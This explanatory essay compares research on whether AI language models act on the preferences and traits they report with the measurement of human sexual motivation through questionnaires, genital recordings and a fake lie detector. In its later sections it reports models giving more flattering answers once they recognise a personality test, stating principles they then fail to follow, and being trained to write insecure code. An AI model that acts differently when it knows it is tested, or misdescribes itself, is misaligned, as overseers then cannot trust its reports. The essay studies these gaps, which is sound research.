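# Whether AI systems act on the preferences and dispositions they report, compared with the measurement of sexual motivation

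## What is being compared, and what it means for two measures to agree

Psychologists can find out what a person wants by asking, or by measuring what the person chooses when the choice means giving something up, how hard the person works for something, or how the body responds. Researchers have begun to question language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and to use some of the other measures on them. A model will usually answer when asked which topics it likes or how honest it is, and a test can then check how far its choices agree with the answer. Sex researchers have faced a similar question about people in the laboratory since at least the late 1960s, and their experience makes a useful comparison.

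In a typical experiment on sexual arousal, a volunteer watches an erotic film while an instrument records their genital response. For men, this is usually a gauge around the penis that measures changes in size. For women, it is usually a small probe that shines light on the vaginal wall to detect changes in blood flow. The volunteer also reports how aroused they feel, by moving a lever during the film or marking a scale afterwards. The two measures sometimes don't match. Some women show a genital response but report no arousal, and some men report arousal but show no genital change. Researchers call the correlation between report and response concordance. It averages about 0.66 in men and 0.26 in women, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

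In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) ran a similarly structured test on language models. They asked three Anthropic models what they would most like to talk about, then put letters on those topics in one room of a virtual environment. Three other rooms held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. When entry was free, 42% of the letters Claude Opus 4 read came from the room with its stated interests. For Claude Sonnet 4, the share was 55%. When the researchers charged 20 coins for that room, 2 for the criticism room and 10 for each of the others, the shares fell to 36% for Opus 4 and 28% for Sonnet 4.

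So Opus 4 largely acted on what it had said, and Sonnet 4 did so clearly only when the room was free. The third model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had also named favourite topics, but it took only 26% of its letters from that room even when it was free, about what random choice among four rooms would give. The coins had no stated use, so it is unclear how much of a sacrifice paying 20 of them was.

### The terms

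A preference is a ranking of one option or outcome above another. It can appear in words or in choices, and saying that a model has one does not imply that the model feels anything. A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way, such as a taste for risk or a habit of honesty. Sexual motivation is the state that makes an animal or person approach and respond to sexual stimuli. Desire is only the conscious part of that state, so researchers can study sexual motivation in rats without settling what rats feel.

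A self-report is any answer that a person or model gives about its own preferences, dispositions or states, such as a tick beside "strongly agree" on a questionnaire or a chatbot's statement that it enjoys philosophy. In a costly test, acting on a preference takes effort or means giving something up, as the coin charge was meant to ensure. In an implicit test, researchers infer an attitude or motive from a task that includes no questions about it, for example from how quickly someone sorts words into categories. The genital recording is a fourth kind of measure, a bodily one. People do not choose their genital responses, so a response does not by itself show that a person wants sex.

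A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and continues it. The prompt might be a question and any accompanying instructions. The model's developer first trains it on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

Post-training comes after the prediction stage and shapes how the model answers, refuses and describes itself. When Tagliabue and Dung looked for models to fill in a wellbeing questionnaire, most of the commercial models they tried declined, some of them nearly every time. They attribute this to training that discourages models from ascribing feelings to themselves. They conclude that a model's denials are no evidence that it lacks feelings if its developer rewarded it for denying them, and that reports of suffering would be equally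 worthless from a model trained always to affirm that it suffers.

### Same order, or same amount

Two measures can rank things in the same order but disagree about the amounts. Suppose three people, or three models, predict how many times in 100 they will turn down a tempting offer, and a researcher then counts how often they do. The table shows two possible results.

| | Predicted | Observed | Correlation | Average error |
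|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trio | 90, 80, 70 | 70, 60, 50 | 1 | 20 points too high |
| Second trio | 70, 60, 50 | 50, 60, 70 | −1 | 0 |

In the first trio, predicted and actual refusals are perfectly correlated, but every prediction is 20 points too high. In the second trio, the average prediction of 60 is exactly right, but the order is reversed, so the member that predicts the most refusals refuses least.

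Rank agreement is how closely two measures match in the order they give people, models or options, and researchers usually express it as a correlation. Level agreement is how closely the values match when both measures use the same scale. In the first trio, the measures agree completely on rank but poorly on level. In the second, they agree on the average but not on the order or the individual values, and a study that reported only averages would miss that disagreement.

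Which kind of agreement matters depends on how the answer will be used. Self-reports that rank three models correctly are enough to pick the most cautious one. But a ranking doesn't help someone decide whether one model is cautious enough to run unsupervised. For that, the predicted rate has to be close to the real one.

Often only rank agreement can be tested. A rating of 7 out of 10 and a 12-millimetre change in circumference share no scale, so their levels cannot be compared, and concordance figures do not measure agreement in level. Levels cannot be compared in the coin experiment either, because the models named topics but never predicted what share of their reading those topics would get. The drop from 42% to 36% therefore measures how Opus 4 responded to a price, not a six-point error in a self-report.

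Some statistics penalise both kinds of disagreement together. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, used one to compare people's scores on the same test in two sessions:

agreement = variance between individuals ÷ (variance between individuals + error variance + variance between sessions)

Variance measures spread. The last term grows when the whole group shifts up or down from one session to the next. For the first trio, with prediction and observation in place of the two sessions, the variance is 100 between individuals, 0 from error and 200 from the shift. The result is 100 ÷ 300, or 0.33, even though the ordinary correlation is 1. Readers need to know which of these numbers "agreement" refers to in a given study.

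### How noise hides agreement

Reliability is the extent to which a measure gives the same result when repeated. Researchers can give the same test twice, some time apart, or compare one part of a test with another within a single session; *The reliability of the serial reaction time task* calls the first test–retest reliability and the second split-half reliability. An unreliable measure cannot correlate strongly with anything, because part of each score is chance. The psychologist Charles Spearman put this into a formula:

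observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Suppose the true correlation between what people report and what they do is 0.6, the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9, and the behavioural test has a reliability of 0.4. The observed correlation will be about the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which is 0.6 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.36. Even if the true correlation were perfect, the observed correlation would be only about 0.6.

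A reliability of 0.4 is realistic for a laboratory task. Hedge and colleagues gave students a set of well-known tasks twice, three weeks apart. In one, the flanker task, people report which way an arrow points while the arrows around it point the same way or the opposite way. The score is how much the conflicting arrows slow them down. Psychologists trust this effect because it appears so dependably, but the score's reliability was 0.40 in the first group of students and 0.57 in the second. The scales of an impulsiveness questionnaire given to the same students had reliabilities between 0.70 and 0.89.

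The paradox in the title is that the task is poor at measuring differences between people for the same reason it works well in experiments. Nearly everyone slows down by a similar amount, so the effect is easy to reproduce but people vary little. Reliability in this sense depends on how much individuals vary as well as on how precise the instrument is.

Correcting for noise can change the conclusion. Hedge and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between two tests of holding back a response, one where people must stop when they hear a tone and one where they must not press a key for a particular letter. Spearman's correction raised it to 0.90. They caution that a corrected figure is still an estimate, because the observed correlation and the reliabilities of the two tests are all uncertain.

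When a questionnaire and a task disagree, the task may be the noisier measure, although people tend to fault the questionnaire, as *A meta-analysis on the relationship between subjective cognitive failures* points out. For example, *Can We Infer Inter-Individual Differences in Risk-Taking From Behavioral Tasks?* describes a series of studies with about 1,500 participants in which the risk-taking tasks had lower test–retest reliability than the questionnaires and agreed less well with one another.

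Language models' choices also vary from session to session. In the free condition of the room experiment, Sonnet 4 took as much as 77% of its letters from the preferred room in some sessions and only 30–35% in others. The researchers would have learned very little from one session, and they ran ten per condition. Averaging over runs is easy with a model, because it does not get bored and does not remember the last session unless someone gives it the record.

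Random error shrinks a correlation towards zero, but it does not make a positive correlation negative, except by chance in a small sample. It also does not explain a gap like the first trio's, because random errors cancel out in an average. If reports average 20 points above behaviour across a large group, something other than random error is raising them.

### Agreement between different kinds of measure

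Reliability alone does not show that a test measures the right thing. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is reliable. For a motive or an attitude, there is no true value to check against, so psychologists look for agreement between different kinds of measures meant to capture the same thing. The support a measure gets from this agreement is called convergent validity. The classic source is Campbell and Fiske (1959), *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*.

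Their matrix is a table of correlations between several traits, each measured by several methods. For example, risk-taking and honesty could each be measured by questionnaire and by task. If the risk questionnaire measures a trait that shows up whichever method is used, it should correlate with the risk task, and more strongly than with the honesty questionnaire. If the two questionnaires instead correlate best with each other, the likely reason is that they share a method, since some people may tick high numbers whatever the question. The risk-taking studies have this problem. Questionnaire scores predicted how often people took real risks better than the tasks did, but the frequency of real risk-taking was also self-reported.

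Tagliabue and Dung apply the same reasoning to models. They argue that any single measure of what a model prefers is easy to dismiss, but if several independent measures correlate across many conditions, the most plausible explanation is that they all measure the same thing. This argument depends heavily on the measures being independent. A questionnaire answer and a change in blood flow come about in very different ways, whereas a model's stated interest and its choice of room are both text from the same program, and post-training may have shaped both. The researchers acknowledge part of this problem. They have to assume that the model's choices come from its preferences rather than from a habit of pleasing people or a developer's safeguard.

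In their scheme, agreement supports both measures, but disagreement is harder to interpret. The model might have no stable preference, it might have one but be unable to report it, or the test might not suit the model.

### Across individuals, across options, over time

The question "Do reports agree with responses?" causes a good deal of confusion because it can mean three things. It can be about differences between individuals, such as whether the people who report the most arousal also show the largest genital response. It can be about options within one individual, such as whether a person responds most to the films she rates highest. It can also be about change over time, such as whether the response rises when the rating does.

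Two measures can be positively correlated within each person but negatively related between people. Suppose two people each watch three films. The first reports arousal of 2, 3 and 4 and shows responses of 6, 7 and 8 in some standard unit. The second reports 6, 7 and 8 and shows responses of 2, 3 and 4. The correlation within each person is a perfect 1, but the person who reports more arousal responds less. A researcher who pooled all six pairs of numbers would get a correlation of −0.71, which describes neither person.

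Two measures can also disagree because they cover different periods. A laboratory task records a few minutes of behaviour, while a questionnaire may ask about the past month or a lifetime. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* gives this as one possible reason why performance on a stopping task was largely unrelated to what people said about themselves.

With language models, comparing across options is usually the practical choice. Three models give three data points, too few for a meaningful correlation across individuals, but a researcher can offer one model hundreds of options. The meaning of "over time" is less obvious for a model, since it could be the course of one conversation or the months between one version and its replacement.

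### Why compare with sex research

Sex researchers measure sexual motivation with questionnaires, genital recordings, tests of how hard an animal will work to reach a partner, and implicit tests with no mention of sex. Few other human motives offer so many chances to see which measures agree.

They also work with people who have reasons to distort their answers. Embarrassment, guilt and ideas about how men and women ought to feel all affect what volunteers will admit, and women who feel more guilt about sex are more reluctant to report arousal in the laboratory. A language model's answers can be distorted in a similar way even if the model feels no embarrassment, because its developer has decided which of the model's statements about itself to reward.

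## What people say about their sexual motivation

Most research on human sexual motivation relies on questionnaires, which are inexpensive and can cover thoughts and feelings that nobody else can observe. But they only work if people know the answers and are willing to give them.

### What the questionnaires ask

The Sexual Desire Inventory, which Spector, Carey and Steinberg published in 1996, is among the most common questionnaires on sexual desire. On one item, people report how often during the last month they would have liked to engage in sexual activity with a partner, from "not at all" (scored 0) to "more than once a day" (scored 7). On other items, they rate the strength of their desire from 0 to 8, such as their desire for sex with a partner when they have sexual thoughts. Researchers add up the items about partners to get one score and the items about solitary sex to get another.

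Doctors and drug companies often use the Female Sexual Function Index, which Rosen and colleagues published in 2000. It covers the past four weeks, and most of its 19 items are about arousal, orgasm, pain and satisfaction. Only two are about desire: how often the woman felt it, and how high its level was. Each answer scores from 1 to 5, and the desire score is

desire = 0.6 × (frequency + level)

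A woman who answers 3 and 4 therefore scores 4.2. The multiplier gives desire the same maximum score, 6, as each of the other parts of the index.

Trait questionnaires are about what a person is usually like, not the past few weeks. In the Trait Sexual Motivation Questionnaire by Stark and colleagues (2015), people rate how well 35 statements describe them. The statements cover solitary sex, the importance of sex, the search for sexual encounters and comparison with other people. How people say they compare with others depends partly on what they believe about other people's sex lives.

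Sexual motivation varies with stress, company and the time of day. In *Sex Drive*, Frankenbach, Weber and colleagues (2022) define a person's overall level as the average of their momentary sexual motivation over time. They count how often sexual thoughts, sexual feelings and masturbation occur as signs of it. They exclude sex with a partner because it also depends on having a partner and on what the partner wants. They also exclude what people will sacrifice for sex, which is closer to a test in which acting on a preference means giving something up. Even the masturbation figures are self-reports rather than observations.

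### From question to answer

*The Psychology of Survey Response* (Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski, 2000) divides answering a survey question, such as "How often did you think about sex in the past month?", into four steps. Survey researchers usually follow this scheme.

People asked how often they thought about sex in the past month first have to interpret the question. Some may count a passing thought about an attractive stranger, while others count only fantasies, so two people who had the same thoughts can give different answers. People also interpret "sexual partner" differently, and some include partners with whom they never had intercourse.

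People answering these questions also have to remember, and few keep a record of their passing thoughts. Frankenbach and colleagues found that the difference between men and women in reported sexual thoughts was larger when questions covered longer periods. They offer two explanations. Answers about longer periods may be more accurate because they give a more precise average, or less accurate because they leave more room for guesses based on ideas about what men and women are like.

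Nobody remembers every occasion, so people give a rough number. One person might count the times they remember and miss some, while another might take a typical day and multiply by 30. Frankenbach and colleagues cite evidence that men and women differ in how much they rely on counting sexual events or estimating them, which can create a gap between their answers even when everyone is trying to be accurate.

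Finally, the person decides what answer to give. Embarrassment and the wish to make a good impression affect this decision, which is the only step at which someone knowingly gives a false answer.

### Testing a sex difference for bias

Men generally report more sexual motivation than women. Some researchers take this as a real difference, while others suspect that men exaggerate and women hold back. Frankenbach and colleagues pooled 856 comparisons from 211 studies with 621,463 participants. They worked with single items, because whole questionnaires mix too many different things. For each item they calculated a standardised difference, known as Hedges' g, which is essentially

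g = (men's average − women's average) ÷ standard deviation within the groups

Men reported a higher sex drive than women by 0.69 standard deviations overall, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.58 to 0.81. The standard deviation measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average. The difference was 0.76 for how often people have sexual thoughts, 0.75 for masturbation and 0.58 for how often they have sexual feelings such as desire. If a man and a woman are picked at random, the man will have the higher reported sex drive about 69% of the time, so many women still report a higher sex drive than many men.

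To find out how much of this could be bias, the researchers looked at questions on which the true averages should be equal. Each time a man and a woman sleep together for the first time, the men's total number of partners rises by one and so does the women's. In a closed heterosexual population with as many men as women, the two averages therefore have to match, even if a few people account for most of the partners. Yet men reported more lifetime partners (0.19), more one-night stands (0.21) and more partners in the past year (0.15). How often people had intercourse showed almost no difference (0.04). The average of the four was 0.15, which the researchers subtracted:

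0.69 − 0.15 = 0.54

They regard 0.54 as a lower bound because they think people feel more pressure to distort the number of people they have slept with than how often they have thought about sex. They also found no sign that the difference was larger in studies with less privacy, or that it had shrunk over the years as attitudes relaxed, both of which would be expected if embarrassment explained all of it.

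The correction assumes that bias on one question carries over to another, but even the four bias questions gave results ranging from 0.04 to 0.21. It also measures only the difference between men's distortion and women's. If both sexes exaggerated equally, their averages would still match and the correction would miss the exaggeration. Some of the 0.15 may not be distortion, since surveys may miss sex workers, whose clients can still count them as partners.

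### The fake lie detector

Another approach is to persuade people that their lies will be detected. In the bogus pipeline procedure, which Jones and Sigall introduced in 1971, a researcher attaches volunteers to a fake lie detector. People who believe it is real have a reason to be honest, because being caught in a lie would be more embarrassing than the truth.

Alexander and Fisher (2003), in *Truth and Consequences*, tried this on 201 unmarried heterosexual students aged 18 to 25, of whom 96 were men and 105 women. They assigned the students at random to three conditions:

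- **Open door.** The student filled in the questionnaire with the door open and a student assistant sitting just outside, and expected to hand it to the assistant afterwards.
- **Anonymous.** The student worked alone behind a closed door and put the questionnaire in a locked box.
- **Lie detector.** The assistant first attached electrodes to the student's hands, forearms and neck. The student then answered "yes" to two questions, "Is your name Bart Simpson?" and the same question with their real name. A fake printout showed a clear difference between the lie and the truth. After that the student worked in private and used the locked box.

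Students in the anonymous condition also wore the electrodes, but during an unrelated task, so that they were handled in the same way as the lie-detector group. None of the students who wore them reported being suspicious of the machine.

| | Open door | Anonymous | Lie detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in solitary sexual behaviours explained by sex | 37% | 19% | 9% |
| Average number of partners, men | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
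| Average number of partners, women | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Tendency to deny ordinary faults (0–19) | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.6 |

The first row combines masturbation with having looked at softcore and hardcore erotica. Men reported more of these behaviours than women in every condition, but the difference was far larger when the door was open and participants thought the assistant might read their answers. Only the women's answers changed significantly, with women reporting more of these behaviours in both the anonymous and lie-detector conditions than in the open-door condition.

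The partner counts are the most quoted result and among the weakest. The difference between men and women shrank and then reversed, as one would expect if women had been underreporting, but the pattern was not statistically significant. Reported age at first intercourse depended on the condition, again only among women, but not quite as predicted, because women gave an earlier age than men in the anonymous condition. The gap between men's and women's attitudes to sex did not depend on the condition. Alexander and Fisher suggest that women may feel freer to express an opinion about sex than to admit to sexual behavior.

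This experiment gives some reason to doubt that 0.54 is a lower bound. If the groups were of equal size, the shares in the first row would correspond to sex differences of roughly 1.5, 1.0 and 0.6 standard deviations. The drop from the anonymous condition to the lie-detector condition is more than twice the 0.15 that Frankenbach and colleagues subtracted, and most of the surveys they pooled had no lie detector. The items also included masturbation, which they counted as a sign of sex drive and expected to be less prone to bias than partner counts. The lie-detector condition had only about 50 students, so the drop could be partly due to chance. But a difference of about 0.6 remained with the lie detector, so the experiment does not suggest that women's reticence explains the whole sex difference.

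Nobody knows whether the answers given to the machine were true, because there was no independent record to check them against. *The elusive concept of sexual motivation* (Ventura-Aquino and Ågmo, 2023) notes that the method's reliability is still unknown. A nervous student might overreport to be safe. PsyPost's *Men and women lie about sex to match gender expectations* reports that in a later experiment by Fisher, women attached to the machine reported more partners than men did. This is possible, since students also sleep with people outside the study, but the averages were no closer to the equality expected in a closed population. The machine does seem to change women's answers more than men's. When Suschinsky, Fisher and colleagues (2020) combined it with genital recordings in *Use of the Bogus Pipeline Increases Sexual Concordance in Women*, agreement between reported and genital arousal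 rose only in women.

People who feel watched change their behaviour as well as their answers, so researchers can't avoid self-presentation just by observing what people do. Milani, Brotto and Kingstone (2019), in *I can see you*, used eye tracking to make people feel observed while they viewed erotic and neutral images, and found that this affected where they looked. Wong and Stephen (2019), in *Eye tracker as an implied social presence*, found a similar effect outside sex research. They recorded everyone's eye movements during a face recognition task, but led some participants to believe they weren't being recorded. Those who knew about the recording looked at videos of people in a way that fitted social norms more closely. A measure of behaviour is only protected from self-presentation if people don't know what the researcher is measuring, or can't control it.

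### Hiding, not knowing, and answering another question

A lie detector, real or fake, can only help when people know the answer and hide it. Self-reports can also go wrong in two other ways, even when the person is completely honest.

One problem with self-reports is that people may not know their own motives. The classic paper *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, collected experiments on how people explain their own behaviour. In one, shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices with a plausible theory, much as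 an outsider would, rather than by observing their own thinking.

Their argument is about causes. They accepted that people know a good deal about what they are feeling and attending to, so the stockings finding gives more reason to doubt someone's explanation of why they want sex than their report that they want it. Touraille and Ågmo (2024), in *Sex Differences in Sexual Motivation in Humans and Other Mammals*, go further, arguing that sexual motivation is partly unconscious and that questions about the past may therefore be unsuitable for measuring it. Ågmo (2025), in *Sexual Motivation (Desire)*, makes the same objection to drug trials that judge treatments by self-report.

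A questionnaire will miss any part of a motive that is unconscious, but it may still rank people correctly by the strength of their motivation. The people with the strongest unconscious motivation may also notice the most desire, though researchers have to test whether this is true.

People can also answer honestly but answer a different question from the one the researcher had in mind. In the meta-analysis, the difference between men and women varied widely with what the item described. It was 0.82 for sexual thoughts about someone other than a current partner, and 0.57 for thoughts about sex with no partner mentioned. For the intensity of desire, it was 0.40 overall and 0.27 when the item mentioned a partner. It was only 0.09 when the item described a romantic situation, so a researcher who wrote only romantic items would conclude that men and women hardly differ.

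*Can sociocultural and contextual factors explain gender differences in sex drive?* (Conley and Yang, 2024), a reply to the meta-analysis, raises a similar problem. It argues that women get worse sex than men, and that this may explain the gender difference in sex drive. On this view, a woman who reports little desire may be accurately describing her desire for the sex she expects to have, but the researcher takes her answer as a measure of her sex drive in general. She might want sex as much as any man if it were as good for her.

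People hide less about their sexual motivation when they answer in private or are led to believe that a lie detector is checking their answers. Asking them several times a day what they are thinking and feeling would reduce forgetting, though it would not uncover anything unconscious. None of these methods helps when the researcher and the respondent understand a question differently, which only a more specific question can fix.

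### What the answers predict

People's answers to one question about sexual motivation predict their answers to others fairly well. In the meta-analysis, reported thoughts, feelings, masturbation and self-rated sex drive correlated with one another at between 0.28 and 0.65. Frankenbach and colleagues count this as convergent validity, but the measures are all self-reports, and people who play down their desire will probably play down their masturbation too. Correlations with number of partners and frequency of intercourse were positive but lower and less consistent. They should be lower, since both behaviors depend on opportunity and on other people.

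Some evidence comes from outside questionnaires. Giargiari and colleagues (2005) found weaker appetitive responses to sexual stimuli in people with low sexual desire. Reported desire may also matter for relationships, as preliminary studies link a mismatch in desire between partners to more conflict and less satisfaction. Comparisons between what people report and independent measures of how strongly they pursue sex are largely missing. Ventura-Aquino and Ågmo argue that researchers could in principle measure this in humans as they do in animals, but have not done so, and that the relationship between questionnaires and behaviour is therefore uncertain.

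Bias can affect the ranking of individuals as well as the averages, because women probably don't all understate their desire equally. If women who feel more guilt about sex understate their desire more, a woman with strong desire and strong guilt can rank below one with less of both.

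## What language models say about their dispositions, and how they then act

Researchers can give a language model a psychological questionnaire almost unchanged. The most common is the Big Five Inventory, whose 44 statements cover openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset). Researchers prompt the model with a statement, such as that the respondent is talkative, and ask it to rate its agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A program reverses the scores for statements that describe the opposite of a trait, then averages the scores for each trait. Value questionnaires work in much the same way, with statements about topics such as equality or social power.

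Because a model's answers vary from run to run, researchers ask the same question many times. They often start a new conversation each time so the model can't see its earlier answers. They may also vary the instructions and the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words.

### Why the answers are steady and flattering

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave questionnaires to six small models before and after post-training. After post-training, the models' answers varied less from run to run, by 40% on the Big Five traits and 45% on self-regulation. The models also reported more openness and agreeableness, and less neuroticism. In *Is Self-knowledge and Action Consistent or Not* (2024), GPT-4 answered a personality questionnaire more reliably than any human respondent, with a reliability of 0.90 compared with a human maximum of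 0.83. Zephyr-7b, a much smaller model, had a reliability of 0.64.

A likely reason is that a model with no post-training can answer a questionnaire as any of the people who might have filled it in, so its answers vary. Post-training teaches it to answer as one character, a helpful and even-tempered assistant, which makes the answers steady. They are also flattering because the developer chose a likeable character. This training doesn't guarantee that the model also acts like the character it describes.

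Models also describe themselves more flatteringly when it is more obvious that they are being tested. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-statement Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes. When GPT-4 saw 20 statements at a time instead of one, its scores moved towards the socially desirable end by an average of 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. Its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. GPT-4 could recognise a personality test from five random statements more than 90% of the time, and telling it that it was taking one affected its scores about as much as showing it five statements. Part of the shift may have come from a tendency to agree with statements, since it roughly halved when the researchers reversed the wording of every statement.

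Newer models can shift their answers just as easily. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered as 50 invented characters with assigned personalities, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, every model's scores moved in the flattering direction on all five traits, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. When the models instead had to choose which of two about equally flattering statements was more accurate, only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant, although the answers matched the assigned personalities somewhat less well. Because the models were told to fake, the experiment shows how easily rating scales can be distorted, but not how much models flatter themselves unprompted.

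### The Personality Illusion

Steady answers would be useful even if they were flattering, as long as they predicted behaviour. Han and colleagues tested this on 12 models that had been through post-training, from small open models to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model filled in the Big Five and self-regulation questionnaires and, in separate conversations, did four tasks adapted from psychology:

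- For risk-taking, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards win points and bad cards lose them.
- For social bias, it matched words linked to two social groups, such as typically Black and typically White names, with good or bad attributes.
- For honesty, it answered factual questions, half of them with invented names or things added, and rated its confidence twice. One score was how well its first rating matched its accuracy, and another was how closely the two ratings agreed.
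- For sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma with no correct answer, then saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. The score was how often it switched to the user's side.

The researchers checked whether traits were related to behavior in the same direction in models as in people. In people, for example, extraverts tend to take more risks, and those with more self-regulation tend to stereotype less. Only about 24% of the relationships in models were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the human direction, where chance would give 50%. The results were poor for every trait, ranging from 45% in the human direction for neuroticism to 62% for agreeableness. Larger models did somewhat better, with 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, but only Qwen3 235B was clearly better than chance.

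The researchers also gave models a persona, a description of a character to adopt. They used three styles of prompt to tell models to be agreeable or self-regulated, then tested whether a model's scores predicted that it had the persona. Reported agreeableness predicted this very well. In one analysis the coefficient was 3.95, so each extra standard deviation of reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by e^3.95, or about 52. For sycophancy, which an agreeable persona should increase, the coefficient was 0.03, so the odds barely changed. The effect on sycophancy was statistically significant in some of the tests, but small and inconsistent.

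The self-regulation persona raised the models' reported self-regulation but had no visible effect on their card choices. It raised reported conscientiousness even more and lowered reported agreeableness and openness, although no one had asked the models to change these traits.

The first half of this study could easily have missed a link between self-reports and behaviour. Even in people, broad traits predict single behaviours weakly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. The researchers also analysed each model separately, so they were mostly comparing runs of one model under different settings. Post-training makes those runs give similar answers, and correlations are hard to detect when scores hardly vary, as with the flanker task. Finding no relationship among runs of GPT-4o does not show whether models that report more agreeableness than others are also more sycophantic. The persona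 results are stronger evidence of a gap between self-reports and behaviour, because the personas changed the self-reports a lot and the behaviour hardly at all.

### General principles and particular cases

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) asks models about principles rather than personality. It pairs each of 23 general questions with several concrete cases that apply the principle. GPT-4.1, for instance, agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to steer a driverless car into one person to spare five pedestrians, but refused when the car would hit two people.

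The researchers asked each general question in ten different wordings. The share of answers that favoured a principle was its stated probability, and the share of concrete choices that followed it was its probability in context. Both are on the same scale, so this is a test of level agreement:

deviation = |probability in context − stated probability|

The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model that endorsed a principle in 90% of its general answers and followed it in 53% of the concrete cases would have a deviation of 0.37. Some of the measured deviation is probably noise, which can't cancel out because the average uses absolute differences.

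Gu and colleagues also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If s is the stated probability and p is the probability in context, it is

divergence = p × ln(p ÷ s) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − s))

A fall from 90% to 50% gives a divergence of 0.51, while a fall from 60% to 20% gives only 0.33. Both are drops of 40 points, but the divergence is larger when the model first stated the principle almost without exception. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.697 and Gemini 0.424. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign of deeper changes in GPT's internal reasoning, but the formula uses the same two probabilities as the simple difference, so it can't show anything about what happens inside the model.

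A third model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had to be left out because it gave a neutral answer to about 84% of the general questions, though it did choose sides in concrete cases. Such a model has no stated principle for its choices to contradict, so it looks more consistent than it may be.

Some of the contradictions are doubtful too. GPT answered that people put looks before money in a partner. It picked the better-looking candidate when told to answer as a man, Peter, but the one with the higher income when told to answer as a woman, Kate. The researchers counted Kate's choice as a deviation. Nottingham, who reviewed the study in a blog post, objects to assigning human roles to a model, and to treating a forced choice of "he" or "she" for a nurse or an engineer as gender bias. The question about looks and money was also about people in general, so the answer to it doesn't contradict a different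 choice for Kate.

GPT explained Kate's choice by saying that she would value compatibility. It did not mention gender, although replacing the man with a woman had changed its answer. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment also gave reasons that left out what had influenced their choices.

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) ran a larger test, ValueActionLens, in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*. They asked models whether they agreed with 56 values, such as equality and social power, in 132 scenarios that combined 12 countries with 11 topics. The models then chose between two written actions, one that expressed the value and one that went against it. In the scenario about health in Nigeria, for example, GPT-4o-mini rejected social power as a value but chose the action that expressed it.

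Shen and colleagues report alignment rates from 0.179 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini. These rates are F1 scores, and because of how the researchers coded the answers, they leave out every case in which the statement and the action both endorse the value. GPT-4o-mini's statement and action conflicted in 1,144 of 7,392 cases, or about 15%. It endorsed most values and usually chose actions to match, and its low score comes from the minority of cases in which it rejected the value in words, in action or both.

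Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another*, paired each question about an opinion or value with a question about what to do in a matching situation. They found frequent mismatches between the two answers in all the models they tested. When they trained models only on the opinion and value questions, the effects on the models' chosen actions were weak and unpredictable. Training only on the action questions did little to change the opinions and values the models stated.

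In all of these studies, the "action" is a choice between written options. The studies show that models answer general and specific questions differently, but they do not show what a model does when its choice has consequences.

### When models describe themselves correctly

There is also good evidence that models can accurately describe some of their own habits. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they gave it a short extra round of training on chosen examples. The examples were economic decisions in which the answer was always the riskier option, but they never described the choices as risky. When the researchers later asked the model about its attitude to risk, it used words like "bold". A version trained on safe choices described itself as cautious, and a model trained to write code with security holes described its code as insecure.

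The models accurately described how much risk they took, as well as whether they were risk-seeking or risk-averse. Across the two groups, self-rated risk-taking correlated closely with actual risk-taking, and there were some signs of the same pattern within each group.

In Betley and colleagues' study, training models on behavior changed their descriptions of themselves, which seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues' result. The difference may arise because Betley and colleagues trained a single strong habit into each model, while the paired questions covered many separate opinions and values, with no shared pattern for the model to describe.

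*Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024) tested whether such a model is only making a good guess about what kind of chatbot gives answers like these. The researchers trained one model to predict features of its own answers to imagined prompts, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option, and trained a second model to predict the first model's answers using records of its behaviour. If self-prediction needed only general knowledge and past examples, the second model should have done as well or better, particularly when it was the more capable of the two. But the first model predicted its own answers more accurately. When the researchers changed its behaviour with further training, its predictions changed to match.

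The advantage held only for simple tasks, and the method failed when the models had to predict longer or more complicated answers, or faced situations unlike those in training. These models had also been trained to predict their own behaviour, unlike the models in the personality studies.

### Narrow questions and stable behaviour

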